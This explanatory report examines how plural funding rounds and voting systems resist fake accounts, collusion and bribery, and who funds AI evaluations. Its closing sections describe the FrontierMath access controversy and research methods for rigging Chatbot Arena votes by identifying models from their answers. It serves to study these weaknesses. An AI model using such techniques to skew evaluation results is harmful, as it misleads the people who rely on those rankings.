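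dDevKit accepted the principle but could not see how it applied. It had been one of the best-matched projects in the previous round, under the same type of formula, and thought its supporters were diverse. The team asked Gitcoin to publish how many of each project's donors Passport had screened out, what share had given to other projects, and how similar they were. Without such figures, a grantee can't tell whether it lost money because Passport rejected its donors or because CO-QF discounted them.

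Releasing more data does not fully solve this. After GG20, Gitcoin released its code, the donations and the donors' similarity scores, and its results now included the number of donors who had passed Passport's screening. One project ranked 271st of 274 by the ratio of match to donations, although more than 80% of its donors had passed the screening. Its organiser suspected that its score had been lowered by 46 tiny gifts from wallets that had donated to about 100 projects at once. Miller replied that he would want to look into it if fewer donations really would have produced a larger match.

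The effect of a single gift can be hard to predict even in a tiny round. In the four-donor example, suppose donor 3 follows the organiser's advice to support more projects and gives another $10 to C. A's raw subsidy then falls from $10 to zero, because donor 3, who is B's only donor, is now also a donor to C, and the organisers exclude her.

Round organisers have had the same trouble. Gitcoin's *GG21 OpenCivics Collaborative Research Round Retrospective* (2024) describes a round with $38,750 for 16 projects, in which CO-QF gave very different results from QF. The organisers traced the difference to the discount on people who had given to just one project, which hurt grantees who had brought their own supporters. They settled on an even blend of the two formulas and complained of having to justify results from "an algorithm we do not fully understand". They also drafted a message for future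 rounds asking anyone who liked only one project to make a small gift to another. That advice would help honest donors, but attackers could also use it to avoid the discount. Miller had acknowledged in 2023 that sorting donors by their exact lists works only if the organisers don't announce it or don't expect people to act strategically.

Another complaint is that CO-QF discounts people who agree independently. It gives no matching money for agreement between two donors who fund exactly the same projects, even if they have never met. In the four-donor example, if donors 3 and 4 had both chosen B for their other gift, A's raw subsidy would have been zero. One of the round managers said he had seen this happen to people who had watched projects deliver round after round and reached the same conclusions about them.

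Someone raised a similar objection to Buterin's formula in 2019, citing people who donate to every environmental project. Buterin conceded that the formula discriminates against strong preferences, but argued that close-knit groups need less help because they can already cooperate in other ways, such as through social pressure or taxes. He also argued that a cause like the climate should attract people who otherwise agree on little. This reply works well for an organised group with money, but less well for scattered people who share a problem and have never organised, such as patients with the same rare disease.

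### Resisting collusion or attracting donors

Part of QF's appeal is that each new supporter can bring a project more matching money. One round manager told Miller and colleagues that donors were excited because a dollar might bring in $100. Under CO-QF, a newcomer who supports one project may bring in almost nothing, so the project has less reason to recruit. Four of the eight managers worried that this would reduce participation. Two others saw a benefit, since donors who must support several projects to attract much matching money may look beyond their friends' work and give more in total.

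Miller described the choice after GG20 as a balance between favouring popular projects, limiting sybils and sparing donors tedious identity checks. Protection against sybils reduces matching for projects that are new or depend on loyal supporters. *GG22 Retrospective* (Allo Builders Team, 2024) compares CO-QF with QF project by project in a GG22 round with a $25,000 pool. Giveth, which nobody accused of cheating, received $2,078 under CO-QF instead of the $4,110 it would have received under QF, because many of its supporters had given only to Giveth. Open Source Observer, whose supporters also funded other projects, received $2,447 instead of $872.

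Some organisers have therefore rejected or diluted CO-QF. Gitcoin's *GG22 Ma Earth Grants Round Retrospective* reports that one environmental team left CO-QF out because it treated projects new to Gitcoin or to cryptocurrency too harshly. Gitcoin's *GG21 CCN Climate Solutions Retrospective* describes another team that combined it with QF after seeing it flatten results in earlier rounds. But a blend restores some of the profit from cheating. If C's 100 fake accounts got nothing under CO-QF and $2,583 under QF, an even blend of the two matches would give them about $1,290.

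It is hard to tell whether CO-QF has driven donors away. Between GG22 and GG24, the number of donors in Gitcoin's QF rounds fell by 95%, but the matching pool also fell by 80% and the number of projects by 87%. The OpenCivics round also lost most of its donors, which its organisers blamed mainly on the lack of a software round running at the same time.

*COCM* (2024), a set of Gitcoin slides, recommends the formula for large, spread-out communities and advises against it for tight-knit ones or for rounds whose organizers want a lot of advertising. A first crowd-funded round of AI evaluations might have a few dozen projects and donors who had never taken part before. Nurses who came only to fund a test of chatbots' answers about drug doses would have donation patterns like those of Crypto Babes Club's supporters. Regular donors from the AI field, who knew several of the projects, would have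 much more influence.

The organisers could define groups by profession or employer instead of by past gifts, so that agreement between nurses and software engineers counted for more than agreement among engineers. *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024) suggests that CO-QF could help with collective decisions about AI alignment, where data on professions and employers might be available. The data would have to come from a reliable source, because if donors described themselves, an attacker could claim whatever mix of professions earned the largest match. The paper lists truthful reporting as a problem for future work.

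According to the slides, CO-QF "is not ironclad", which is consistent with the proof by Gitcoin's analysts that donation records alone cannot rule out sybils. Some collusion also leaves no suspicious pattern for any formula to discount. A participant in the discussion of Buterin's proposal pointed out that two conspirators who never donate to the same project could each persuade innocent strangers to fund a worthless one. Buterin agreed and doubted that any funding mechanism could tell a real public good from a fake one whose supporters had been fooled. A briber could also pay established donors with varied giving records to add one more project, and CO-QF would reward those donors for their diversity.

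## Do secret ballots or selected voters prevent vote buying?

A secret ballot makes votes hard to buy because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. It doesn't stop fake accounts or people who back the buyer's project because they also gain from it. Hand-picking the voters keeps out fake accounts, but a briber then has fewer people to win over, and each of them directs more money.

### How MACI hides a vote

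Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI) is an encrypted voting system in which voters cannot prove to a briber how they voted. Buterin proposed it in 2019, in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, and a team called Privacy Stewards of Ethereum (PSE) develops it. According to PSE's *State of Private Voting 2026*, the current version works as follows:

1. A voter creates a private key, which she uses to sign messages, and a matching public key, which identifies her. She registers the public key on the blockchain after passing whatever check the organisers have chosen, such as proof of personhood.
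2. She joins a particular poll, which can have further entry rules, and proves that she holds the private key.
3. She signs her vote, encrypts it so that only she and the poll's coordinator can read it, and publishes it. She can vote again later, and only her latest valid vote counts.
4. At any time during the poll, she can send an encrypted message that replaces her key with a new one. Votes signed with the old key then stop counting.
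5. When the poll closes, the coordinator decrypts the messages, adds up the valid votes and publishes the totals. A zero-knowledge proof accompanies them, which lets anyone check that the count is right without seeing any individual vote.

A voter can defeat a briber by secretly changing her key. Suppose he offers her $50 to back project X. She changes her key, then signs a vote for X with the old key and shows him the contents of the message. He can confirm that the message is on the blockchain and votes for X, but he can't tell whether she had already cancelled the key. The coordinator ignores the message, and she votes as she likes with the new key.

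Encryption alone would not stop voters from proving to a buyer how they voted. PSE compared 12 private voting systems and found that only four fully prevent this. PSE's own Semaphore system hides who cast each vote, but a voter can still reveal her secret inputs to a buyer as evidence of how she voted.

Without such evidence, a briber has to trust the people he pays to do as he asks. An employer could still ask staff to support a particular AI evaluation, but could not check who had complied.

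### What a briber can still do

In the discussion of Buterin's proposal, a reader pointed out a weakness at the start of a poll. The first person to send a message can vote and then replace her key with one that nobody can use. If she reveals both messages, a briber knows that her vote is final. The next voter can do the same, and so on. A hidden message from somebody else casts doubt on the later votes but can cancel only one key. If ten hidden messages came first and 100 people then sold their votes in this way, at least 90 of the votes would have to be genuine. A briber could pay each seller 90% of the going price and be sure of getting what he paid for. One suggested remedy was to have the voting software change everyone's key as soon as the poll opens, which would put many hidden messages ahead of any seller.

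A voter could also sell her private key. Buterin's design discourages this by requiring a deposit that anyone who holds the key can take. The buyer also risks the seller changing the key first. Buterin acknowledged that these deterrents fail if the key is held in secure hardware that blocks any change the buyer doesn't know about. Another reader suggested that a buyer could simply point a camera at the voter's screen. The reply was that most of MACI's benefit comes from stopping bribes that work entirely online, and that a watched voter could use another computer.

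ctrlc03 (2025), MACI's team lead, writes in *2025 High Level Roadmap and recap* that organisers usually installed a new copy of MACI for each vote, so someone who sold a key gave up only that vote. Version 3 lets a single registration serve many polls, so someone who sells a key gives up later votes too. This would not help people who never controlled their keys, such as the Idena members whose accounts puppeteers controlled in practice.

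MACI also does not detect false registrations. Its documentation assumes an identity system in which each legitimate member controls one key. Someone with 100 accounts knows how all of them voted without needing proof. Likewise, employees who hold shares in a company may, without being asked, vote for a project that helps the company.

A briber can also learn something from the published totals. If he pays 20 people to back a project and it finishes with almost nothing, he knows that most of them cheated. He could instead promise every voter a reward if the project does well, but each would then get it whatever she did, which restores the incentive to free-ride.

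### What the coordinator must be trusted with

MACI's coordinator can read every vote. A dishonest coordinator could tell a briber which voters had voted as agreed, and the voters would never know. The coordinator can't publish a false total, because the proof would fail. But the coordinator can refuse to publish a result they dislike, and if they lose the decryption key, the poll has no result. PSE therefore rates MACI's resistance to censorship as only partial.

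An organiser who doesn't want to rely on one person has few mature alternatives. PSE credits three other systems with fully preventing voters from proving how they voted. One of them, SIV, also has an authority that can see and disclose votes. The other two, DAVINCI and Enclave, spread the work across several operators, but PSE rates their maturity as medium-low and low respectively. In 2025, ctrlc03 announced plans to begin splitting MACI's coordinator role among several parties, using cryptography that lets them count votes without any of them reading the ballots.

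Anyone running a funding round for AI evaluations would have to choose a coordinator with no stake in which tests are funded. Secret votes also deprive auditors of the records they would use to look for collusion.

### MACI in real funding rounds

The QF platform clr.fund combines MACI with BrightID, the identity system based on personal connections. Its launch plan, *Trust-minimized quadratic matching (clr.fund)*, warned that someone might use bribery to get a project onto the list before voting starts, which secret voting can't prevent. Places were scarce because MACI then limited a round to 16 projects, although tests with 1,024 had succeeded. The designers considered letting the community choose the list in a separate vote, but it would have had no protection against collusion. They also suggested a "kill switch" in case every project on the list had got there through bribery. If enough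 voters, perhaps half, chose to cancel the round, the money would be saved for the next one.

Gitcoin's *clr.fund* reports that total funding through the platform exceeded $2 million by the end of 2024. *Guide to Contributing to Ethereum Colombia clrfund round* lists ETHStaker, ETHPrague and ETHBarcelona among the groups that used it. These rounds show that organisers can run the system, but they provide little evidence of how much bribery it prevented, since nobody can count the bribes that people decided not to offer.

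Gitcoin used MACI for the privacy round of GG24 in October 2025 and Human Passport to screen the voters. *GG24 Privacy Round Retrospective* (Guilding, 2025) reports that 93 of 121 applicants were accepted and shared 35.41 WETH, a token representing the cryptocurrency ether. The leading project, dev3pack, got 6.44 WETH, or 18% of the total, while the lowest got 0.0016. The round recorded 7,427 votes, but Guilding doesn't give the number of voters, and one person can cast several votes under a quadratic rule.

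The organisers recorded many practical problems:

- They had to reinstall the round's contracts at the last minute, and five projects had to apply again.
- Projects could not edit their applications after submitting them.
- Voters had to leave the site to get a Passport, and the instructions did not fully explain which blockchain network to use.
- One voter, who called it the worst Gitcoin round so far, tried several times and still wasn't sure that the votes or donations had gone through.
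- The round used an older version of MACI, and the organisers announced it only a few weeks before it opened.

Guilding's summary says that private voting "prevented vote manipulation", but the round provides no evidence for this. The organisers had said coercion was not a concern, and they chose MACI mainly to stop voters from following the crowd. They also acknowledged that a large, coordinated community could have swung the result, and did not know whether one had. Privote, which helped run the round and provided its voting site, was also a candidate and received substantial funding. Human Passport had the same conflict of interest in the developers' round.

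MACI's future in public funding is uncertain. ctrlc03 reported "a diminished interest and need for private voting in public goods funding", and the team turned to votes within DAOs. In *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues judge that MACI is still limited to medium-sized votes because it is hard to use.

### Optimism's selected voters

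Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, avoids fake voters by choosing its voters. Its retroactive funding programme pays projects for work they have already done, and community members called badgeholders decide how to divide the money. In the first round, 22 badgeholders divided $1 million among 58 projects by a quadratic vote, according to Buterin's *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021). *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) reports that four rounds had paid out more than $100 million by 2025.

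Each badgeholder has one fixed allowance of votes, so opening more accounts gains nothing. But each voter in the first round directed about $45,000 on average, compared with $233 for each donor in GG24's QF rounds, so a briber could afford to offer a badgeholder far more.

Two badgeholders can also collude without a briber by splitting their votes, which multiplies each partner's power by √2. Suppose each has 100 tokens and cares only about their own favourite project. Under quadratic voting, 100 tokens given to one project count as √100, or ten, votes. If both voters split their tokens equally between the two favourites, each project receives √50 votes from each voter, or about 14.1 in total instead of ten. They gain because the first tokens a voter gives to a project add more votes than later ones do. In a larger ring, k voters who each spread their tokens equally over all k favourites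 multiply their power by √k, so ten voters would more than triple theirs.

Vote trading could considerably change how the money is divided. If 22 voters divided $1 million and each put all their tokens on a different project, every project would get about $45,500. If two of the voters each moved half their tokens to the other's project, those two projects would get about $62,000 each, and the other 20 would each lose about $1,600.

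Like the deals between project owners, this bargain is more likely to hold when the same people meet in every round, so *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* recommends replacing badgeholders regularly. This would lose some of the expertise the organisers chose them for. Secret ballots would make it harder for partners to check that each voted as agreed, though with only 22 voters the totals might reveal that someone broke the deal.

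### Which voting rule is hardest to manipulate?

In Round 2, Optimism changed its voting rule to divide the money in proportion to the average number of tokens each project received. Voters gain nothing by swapping tokens under this rule, because two votes of 50 tokens still add up to 100. But if the average leaves out voters who gave a project nothing, opponents can lower it by giving a trivial amount, which *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* calls a phantom vote. Including those voters as zeros in the average removes this problem.

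Rounds 3 and 4 used versions of the median, the middle vote when all the votes are in order. One extreme vote usually has little effect on a median, but it can sometimes move the median more than the mean. In an example from the same paper, four voters give a project nothing and four give it 100, so both the mean and the median are 50. One more vote of zero lowers the mean to 44.4 and the median to zero.

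The paper recommends quadratic voting, partly on the basis of 10,000 simulated rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. It scores each attack by how much the attack changes the division of money, with zero meaning no change. Collusion between projects scored about 0.25 under quadratic voting and more than 9,000 under both average and median voting. These scores aren't comparable because, in the published formulas, the attack on quadratic voting leaves honest voters' ballots unchanged, while the attacks on the other two rules reduce every vote outside the colluding group to almost nothing. The paper also proves that average voting gives colluders no extra power, provided all zeros count, and this proof is more reliable than that part of the simulation.

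Briman and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They recommend a rule called majoritarian moving phantoms, whose phantoms are numbers that the rule itself adds to the real ballots. For each project, the rule takes the median of the voters' ballots and these numbers. It starts with all the added numbers at zero and raises them to 100% one after another until the projects' shares add up to the whole budget. If the voters' own medians add up to too much, this is the same as lowering the largest of them to a common ceiling, provided no project goes below its lowest ballot. An invented vote shows the result:

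| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1's ballot | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Voter 2's ballot | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Voter 3's ballot | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 43.3% | 26.7% | 30% |
| Median | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Majoritarian moving phantoms | 35% | 30% | 35% |

The medians add up to 120%, so the rule lowers A and C to 35%.

The main attraction of moving phantoms is that voters do best by stating their real preferences. Suppose voter 1 exaggerates and puts 100% on A. Under the average rule, the total gap between the result and her real preferences across the three projects falls from 40 percentage points to about 33, but under moving phantoms it grows from 50 points to 60.

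This protection depends on voters wanting the whole division to match their own. Voter 1's exaggeration still raises A's share from 35% to 50% under moving phantoms. If somebody had paid her to help A, or if she worked for A, she might care only about that share. The rule discourages misleading votes from people with views about the whole budget, but it doesn't address bribery.

Briman and colleagues also estimated the cost of bribery directly, using data from Round 4, in which 108 badgeholders voted on 229 projects. They calculated how many tokens a briber would need to move to raise a project's funding by between 1% and 30%. Bribery was more expensive under moving phantoms than under Optimism's past rules. But the differences between moving phantoms and the Round 3 and 4 rules in fairness, and in how closely the result matched an assumed correct division, were often small and not statistically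 significant. The model leaves out deals that badgeholders make before voting, so it can't show how well moving phantoms would resist the kind of deal that gives two colluders their √2 advantage.

According to dwddao and colleagues, using medians reduced the influence of voters with conflicts of interest but made the awards too similar, with the top 1% of projects receiving only about six times the median award. Voters also struggled to judge so many projects in Round 3.

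### Models that propose and juries that check

Deep Funding is meant to reduce the voters' workload. Models propose how to divide the money among many projects, and a human jury checks a sample of their judgements. Gitcoin's *GG24 Domains and Allocations* (2025) lists it as one of two mechanisms for funding developers' tools. The two mechanisms had a combined target of $600,000. *AI ImpactQF + Regen Coordination Global GG23 Retrospective* describes an earlier Gitcoin environmental round, in GG23, that set aside $6,000 of its $96,000 pool for AI agents to evaluate and allocate.

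When the crowd doesn't vote, an attacker would have to influence the models or the jury instead of buying crowd votes. Random checks are better at catching widespread bias than a single favour. If jurors checked 100 of 1,000 proposed allocations, they would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one distorted allocation if there were 20, but only a 10% chance if there were one. They must also recognise a distorted allocation when they see it. Whoever picks the jurors and writes their questions would have influence over the whole pool, so the mechanism moves the risk of capture to a smaller group.

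### Expert review against automatic rewards

Traditional grantmaking relies on a small group too. *Exploring the Susceptibility to Fraud of Monetary Incentive Mechanisms* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) compares Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, a government fund run by experts, with an automatic system for rewarding open-source software. The fund had €17 million to spend in 2024. Applicants explain why their software matters, and staff technologists and outside experts review the applications in a process that can take six months. The fund then pays as the project reaches agreed milestones.

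The automatic system, tea, is meant to reward software packages with tokens according to a score based on how many other packages depend on them. Creating packages is free, so developers can raise a package's score by creating others that depend on it. During a test, when the tokens had no monetary value yet, participants flooded npm, a registry of JavaScript software, with fake packages. Swierzy and colleagues identified 71,710 of them, about 2% of the registry. They checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found no mistakes. The fakes made up 532 of the 1,000 packages with the most direct dependents, a list security researchers had previously used as a source of trustworthy software.

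The attack on tea would not work against the Sovereign Tech Fund. Someone who invented a project would have to fake years of history well enough to convince several reviewers. Someone who impersonated a real project might pass the review, but could not deliver the milestones without access to its code. Swierzy and colleagues conclude that the fund has a low susceptibility to fraud if its assessments are thorough. They base this conclusion on reasoning through possible attacks, because the fund publishes few details of how it judges applications. They also compare experts with tea's automatic score, and tea has no crowd of donors, so the comparison supports human review of projects before a funding round more than it supports replacing the donors.

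Resistance to fraud is not the only consideration in choosing who should decide what gets funded. dwddao and colleagues write that expert evaluation "concentrates power and lacks democratic mandate". Swierzy and colleagues judged that for a corrupt insider at the Sovereign Tech Fund, the effort and risk would outweigh the gain, because several people assess each application. That judgment concerns someone trying to steal grant money. A company that wanted to keep an unwelcome AI evaluation from being funded might value a rejection far more than the grant, and it could get one by persuading a few reviewers that the proposal was weak. Expert funds usually review applications in private and give little feedback, so the rejected applicant might not be able to tell that anyone had interfered.

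## Who pays for AI evaluations now, and how have they been influenced?

AI labs, governments and a few philanthropic funders pay for almost all AI evaluation, and small groups of staff or experts decide which tests to fund. There is no public record of a plural funding round paying for an AI evaluation. The best-documented cases of influence involve FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for, and Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on which of two AI models gave the better answer.

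### The present funders

Labs do much of the testing of their own models. They choose the tests, can run them before a model's release, and decide which results to publish. They rarely disclose what the work costs. They also control what outsiders can test. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a 2025 call for better evaluations, warned that outside evaluators already faced "significant access constraints" and that tighter security would make access harder. A crowd could therefore fully fund a test of an unreleased model and still be unable to run it.

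Labs also pay for some outside research through the AI Safety Fund, set up in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the backers as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, several philanthropies and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The first grants went to researchers the fund had approached, for work on evaluations, red-teaming and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The fund would pay only for research on model versions already deployed, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. In December 2025, the Forum announced more than $5 million for 11 further grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals. Their projects include automated red-teaming for biological risks and tests of how well AI agents can hack. Some, such as a study of sanctions among groups of AI agents, are not evaluations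 in the usual sense.

The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran the fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association founded by the same four companies, took over. The labs' own association now manages the money for independent tests of its members' models. Nobody has produced evidence that the Forum turned down a proposal because the results might embarrass a member. Such evidence would be hard for an outsider to find, because the announcement lists the winners but not the reasons for rejections.

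The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models itself and gives grants. The institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, that pays universities and non-profits between £50,000 and £200,000 a project. A member of the institute's staff works with each shortlisted applicant to refine the proposal before the final decision. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, once the researchers have reported on their milestones. These terms protect public money and give the institute a good deal of influence over the shape of a project. A separate programme, on risks to systems such as hospitals and financial markets, chose 20 projects.

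Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has influenced evaluation mainly through its choice of topics. In November 2023, it invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents. Two of the resulting benchmarks were LAB-Bench, on biology research, and Cybench, on hacking. The British and American government institutes later used both to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, so a private funder's choices helped determine what two governments measured.

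The 2025 call was narrower. For new benchmarks, Open Philanthropy wanted tests of agents' ability to do things that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research, escaping human oversight or carrying out cyberattacks. It would consider tests of other abilities only if applicants could show that those abilities were necessary for such a catastrophe. A test of whether chatbots give nurses the right drug doses would not have qualified. The call closed in April 2025, and Open Philanthropy directed later applicants to its general programme on AI governance.

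Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, spreads the decisions more widely by giving budgets to individual experts, called regrantors, who each decide alone what to support. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports 22 regrantors and $5.1 million in grants since the programme began. In the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, they made 146 grants worth $2.0 million. Based on the grant titles, about $140,000 of that, or 7%, appears to have paid for evaluation work. The largest sums were $50,000 from three regrantors for Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that run on the AI Security Institute's open-source software, and $41,000 from one regrantor for a study of AI models' ability to attack computer systems.

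Some regrantors have close ties to the field. Neel Nanda, for example, has worked at Google DeepMind, and Ethan Perez at Anthropic. But Manifund names the regrantor behind every grant and often gives a reason, so readers who distrust a grant know whom to ask. Some regrantors also mention their conflicts of interest. When one gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, she said her employer was working with it.

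None of these funders has settled who should write the tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford paper, describes four arrangements: a government develops the evaluation itself, a government hires a contractor, a third party develops it with a grant, or the AI company develops it. The paper applies nine criteria in two steps to identify which developers are capable of producing a given evaluation and which are suitable. An AI company may know its own model better than anyone but still be a poor choice to test it, because it has an interest in the result. A patients' group has no such conflict, but it may lack the skills, or the sensitive information needed to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

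A plural round would fit the third arrangement, with a crowd in place of the usual grant committee. Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend accrediting evaluators and having brokers arrange access to companies' models. Both measures would help a round's organisers vet projects.

### Plural rounds and AI

The closest Gitcoin has come to a round about AI was a proposal for GG24. Mehta's *AI Builders Domain* (2025) suggested funding projects on Ethereum that planned to use AI in their products or operations. A panel of experts would have picked the winners instead of the crowd, and the money would have paid for using AI models, not for testing them.

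The proposal required each applicant to supply a chatbot loaded with information about the project, which judges would question instead of reading a form. Judges could ask to see the information the chatbot had been given, but the applicant would write and update it. The judges would also use the same chatbot to check progress before releasing more money.

Two reviewers scored the proposals, and *GG24 Domain Proposal Aggregation* (2025) ranks AI Builders 11th of the 18 eligible ones. The reviewers called it innovative but wrote that it needed verification safeguards, other funders and a scoring guide for judges. Gitcoin went ahead with six themes, or "domains", for GG24, including privacy, developer tools and research on public goods, but none for AI.

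*Early thinking on GG25* suggested focusing the next round, GG25, on one or two fast-growing fields, with money from a coalition of funders. AI evaluation could be one of those fields, but Gitcoin also wanted to keep its spending low and use the round to find projects it might invest in. A sponsor with a financial stake in the companies being tested would have a conflict of interest in hosting a safety evaluation.

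### EA Community Choice

The closest precedent outside cryptocurrency is a funding round that Manifund ran in August and September 2024 for the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. Manifund (2024) announced a budget of $200,000 from an anonymous donor. Participants received half to give away, and Manifund used QF to divide the other half as matching funds.

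Every participant could claim $100, plus up to seven $100 bonuses for things like pledging a tenth of their income, organising a local group, working full-time for an EA organisation or having a high score on the movement's forum. The most established members could therefore direct $800. Under the square-root rule, an $800 gift to one project carries about 2.8 times the weight of a $100 gift. According to one commenter, the money for participants ran out within hours. People could also add their own money, which the pool also matched.

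Giving donors the money solves one problem with QF, that poor people have less to give, but it also makes fake accounts more attractive. A sybil attacker in a Gitcoin round has to put up the donations, even if the money later comes back. Here, each fake account would have received at least $100. A project leader who opened ten and claimed two bonuses on each could have directed $3,000 to their own project before any match.

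A reader asked what would stop someone from making 100 accounts. The organiser, Austin Chen, said he planned to rely mostly on what people reported about themselves, with perhaps a quick check that they existed. Manifund would also watch how people signed up, and donations would be public. Chen said he generally trusted the community, that the sums were small, and that nobody could withdraw the money for themselves. He thought the worst outcome was that "some people get to direct more funding than they properly deserve".

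It is only partly reassuring that participants couldn't pocket the money, because the rules let them donate to projects they had worked on if they said so in a comment. A few gave their whole allowance to their own projects. For future rounds, Chen suggested requiring each participant to put in $10 of their own, which they would lose if they had lied about their qualifications. That stake is small compared with a $100 bonus. If liars who are caught lose both, and they value the money they direct as much as cash, they gain on average from lying unless the organisers catch more than 90% of them.

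The rules on coordination were also loose. One commenter urged Manifund to say what it would not allow, since most people would see nothing wrong with agreeing to support each other's projects. Another said he had assumed such deals were basically fine if the other person cared somewhat about the project. In a QF round, these deals are the reciprocal backing that Pasquini found profitable for project owners on Gitcoin.

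Manifund's page for the *EA Community Choice* round lists 79 grants and 340 participants. The round's Manifund account paid out $99,230 in matching money to 54 projects, and the four largest matches made up 64% of that total.

| Project | Match |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong | $24,628 |
| Act I, on the behaviour of several AI models and people in conversation | $14,830 |
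| Connect For Animals | $14,216 |
| New Roots Institute | $10,071 |
| Median of all 54 projects | about $480 |

A 5% cap like the one in GG24's software round would have limited each of the top four projects to about $5,000. We can't tell from the payments alone whether they won through wide support, hard campaigning or a few generous donors. There appears to be no public report of fake accounts or paid donors in the round, but with so little checking, that is only weak evidence that nobody cheated.

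In the same discussion, a commenter advised donors to split their money in proportion to how effective they thought each project was. This is right when the matching money is unlimited, but another reader showed that it can fail with a fixed pool. Suppose there are three donors with $1 each. One gives to project B and one to project C. The third likes A and B equally and thinks C is useless. If the third donor gives the whole dollar to B and the pool is divided in proportion to the QF amounts, B gets 80% of it. If they split the dollar equally between A and B, those two projects together get only 77%, so an honest split gives more to the project they think is useless. The first commenter agreed but expected the error to be small because each project would get only a small part of the pool, though Lightcone ended up receiving a quarter of it.

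Act I is the closest thing to an AI evaluation that a plural round is known to have funded. It studied model behaviour by looking at what happens when several models and people interact, but its stated aim was exploration rather than structured testing. The other AI projects in the round included training courses, videos, office space and campaigns, and most received a few hundred dollars.

Some readers were uneasy about the anonymous sponsor. One argued that anyone who took the money was relying on Manifund's judgement of a person they could not assess themselves. Chen replied that the donor was a committed member of the movement whom he deeply respected, and another commenter, who knew the donor behind a separate Manifund programme, defended that arrangement. Such reassurance may be enough for grants of a few hundred dollars to community groups, but an undisclosed sponsor matters much more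 when it makes the product being tested.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original mathematics problems hard enough to take specialists hours or days. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%, which many people saw as a leap in reasoning.

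On the same day, Epoch revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which the first versions had not mentioned. In January 2025, a post on LessWrong drew attention to the change, and it emerged that OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of the questions and answers. Several of the mathematicians who wrote the problems told Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, that they had not known about OpenAI's privileged access.

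Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, accepted that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch was holding back the solutions to 50 of them to check for unfair advantage.

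No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or their answers, but access to a test can help a developer in other ways. The developer can see which skills the test measures and run it repeatedly while choosing between versions of a model. When Open Philanthropy mentioned the score, it cautioned that OpenAI had run the test itself, had used much more computing power than earlier attempts, and had access to the benchmark.

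In April 2025, Epoch, which wrote the problems, tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and the model scored about 10%. OpenAI's own result, which had made the news, could still be correct, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power and the two tests used different sets of problems. But the difference shows how much the result depended on who ran the test and how, which is why Thurnherr and colleagues worry about the blurred line between developing an evaluation and conducting one.

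Epoch now describes OpenAI's funding and access alongside the benchmark. That helps anyone reading a score today, but the mathematicians had to decide whether to take part before they knew about either. The sponsor gained its advantage through ordinary contract terms on ownership, access and confidentiality, without fake accounts, bribes or votes. A QF round would leave all three terms open unless its organisers fixed them in advance.

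### Rigging the votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, two models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, so a model gains more from beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Labs advertise high positions on the leaderboard, which gives them a reason to care about the votes.

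Small differences in rating correspond to very small differences in performance. On the usual scale, a model rated ten points above another should win about 51.4% of their battles. If a model has won half of 10,000 battles against equal opponents, about 300 extra votes in its favour would raise its win rate to 51.4% and its rating by ten points, which can move it up several places where models are closely rated.

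The main protection is that voters don't know which models they are judging. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that an attacker can get around this by training classifiers to recognise models from their answers. Their classifiers identified the right model more than 95% of the time. An attacker could then vote for the target model whenever it appeared. In a simulation, roughly a thousand votes were enough to alter the leaderboard.

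Waiting for the target to appear is slow, though. With about 190 models on the site, any one model is in about 1% of battles, so an attacker would need to go through nearly 30,000 battles to cast 300 useful votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a quicker method. Because the site calculates all the ratings together, a vote between two other models slightly changes the target's position. For example, an attacker can vote against a close rival whenever it appears, or against models that the rival has beaten. In tests on about 1.7 million past votes, Min, Pang and colleagues improved a model's ranking with only hundreds of new votes.

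Neither team rigged the live site, so these experiments show only that an attack was feasible. Careless voting can have a similar effect. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) estimated that if 10% of votes were poor quality, a model's rank could change by up to five places.

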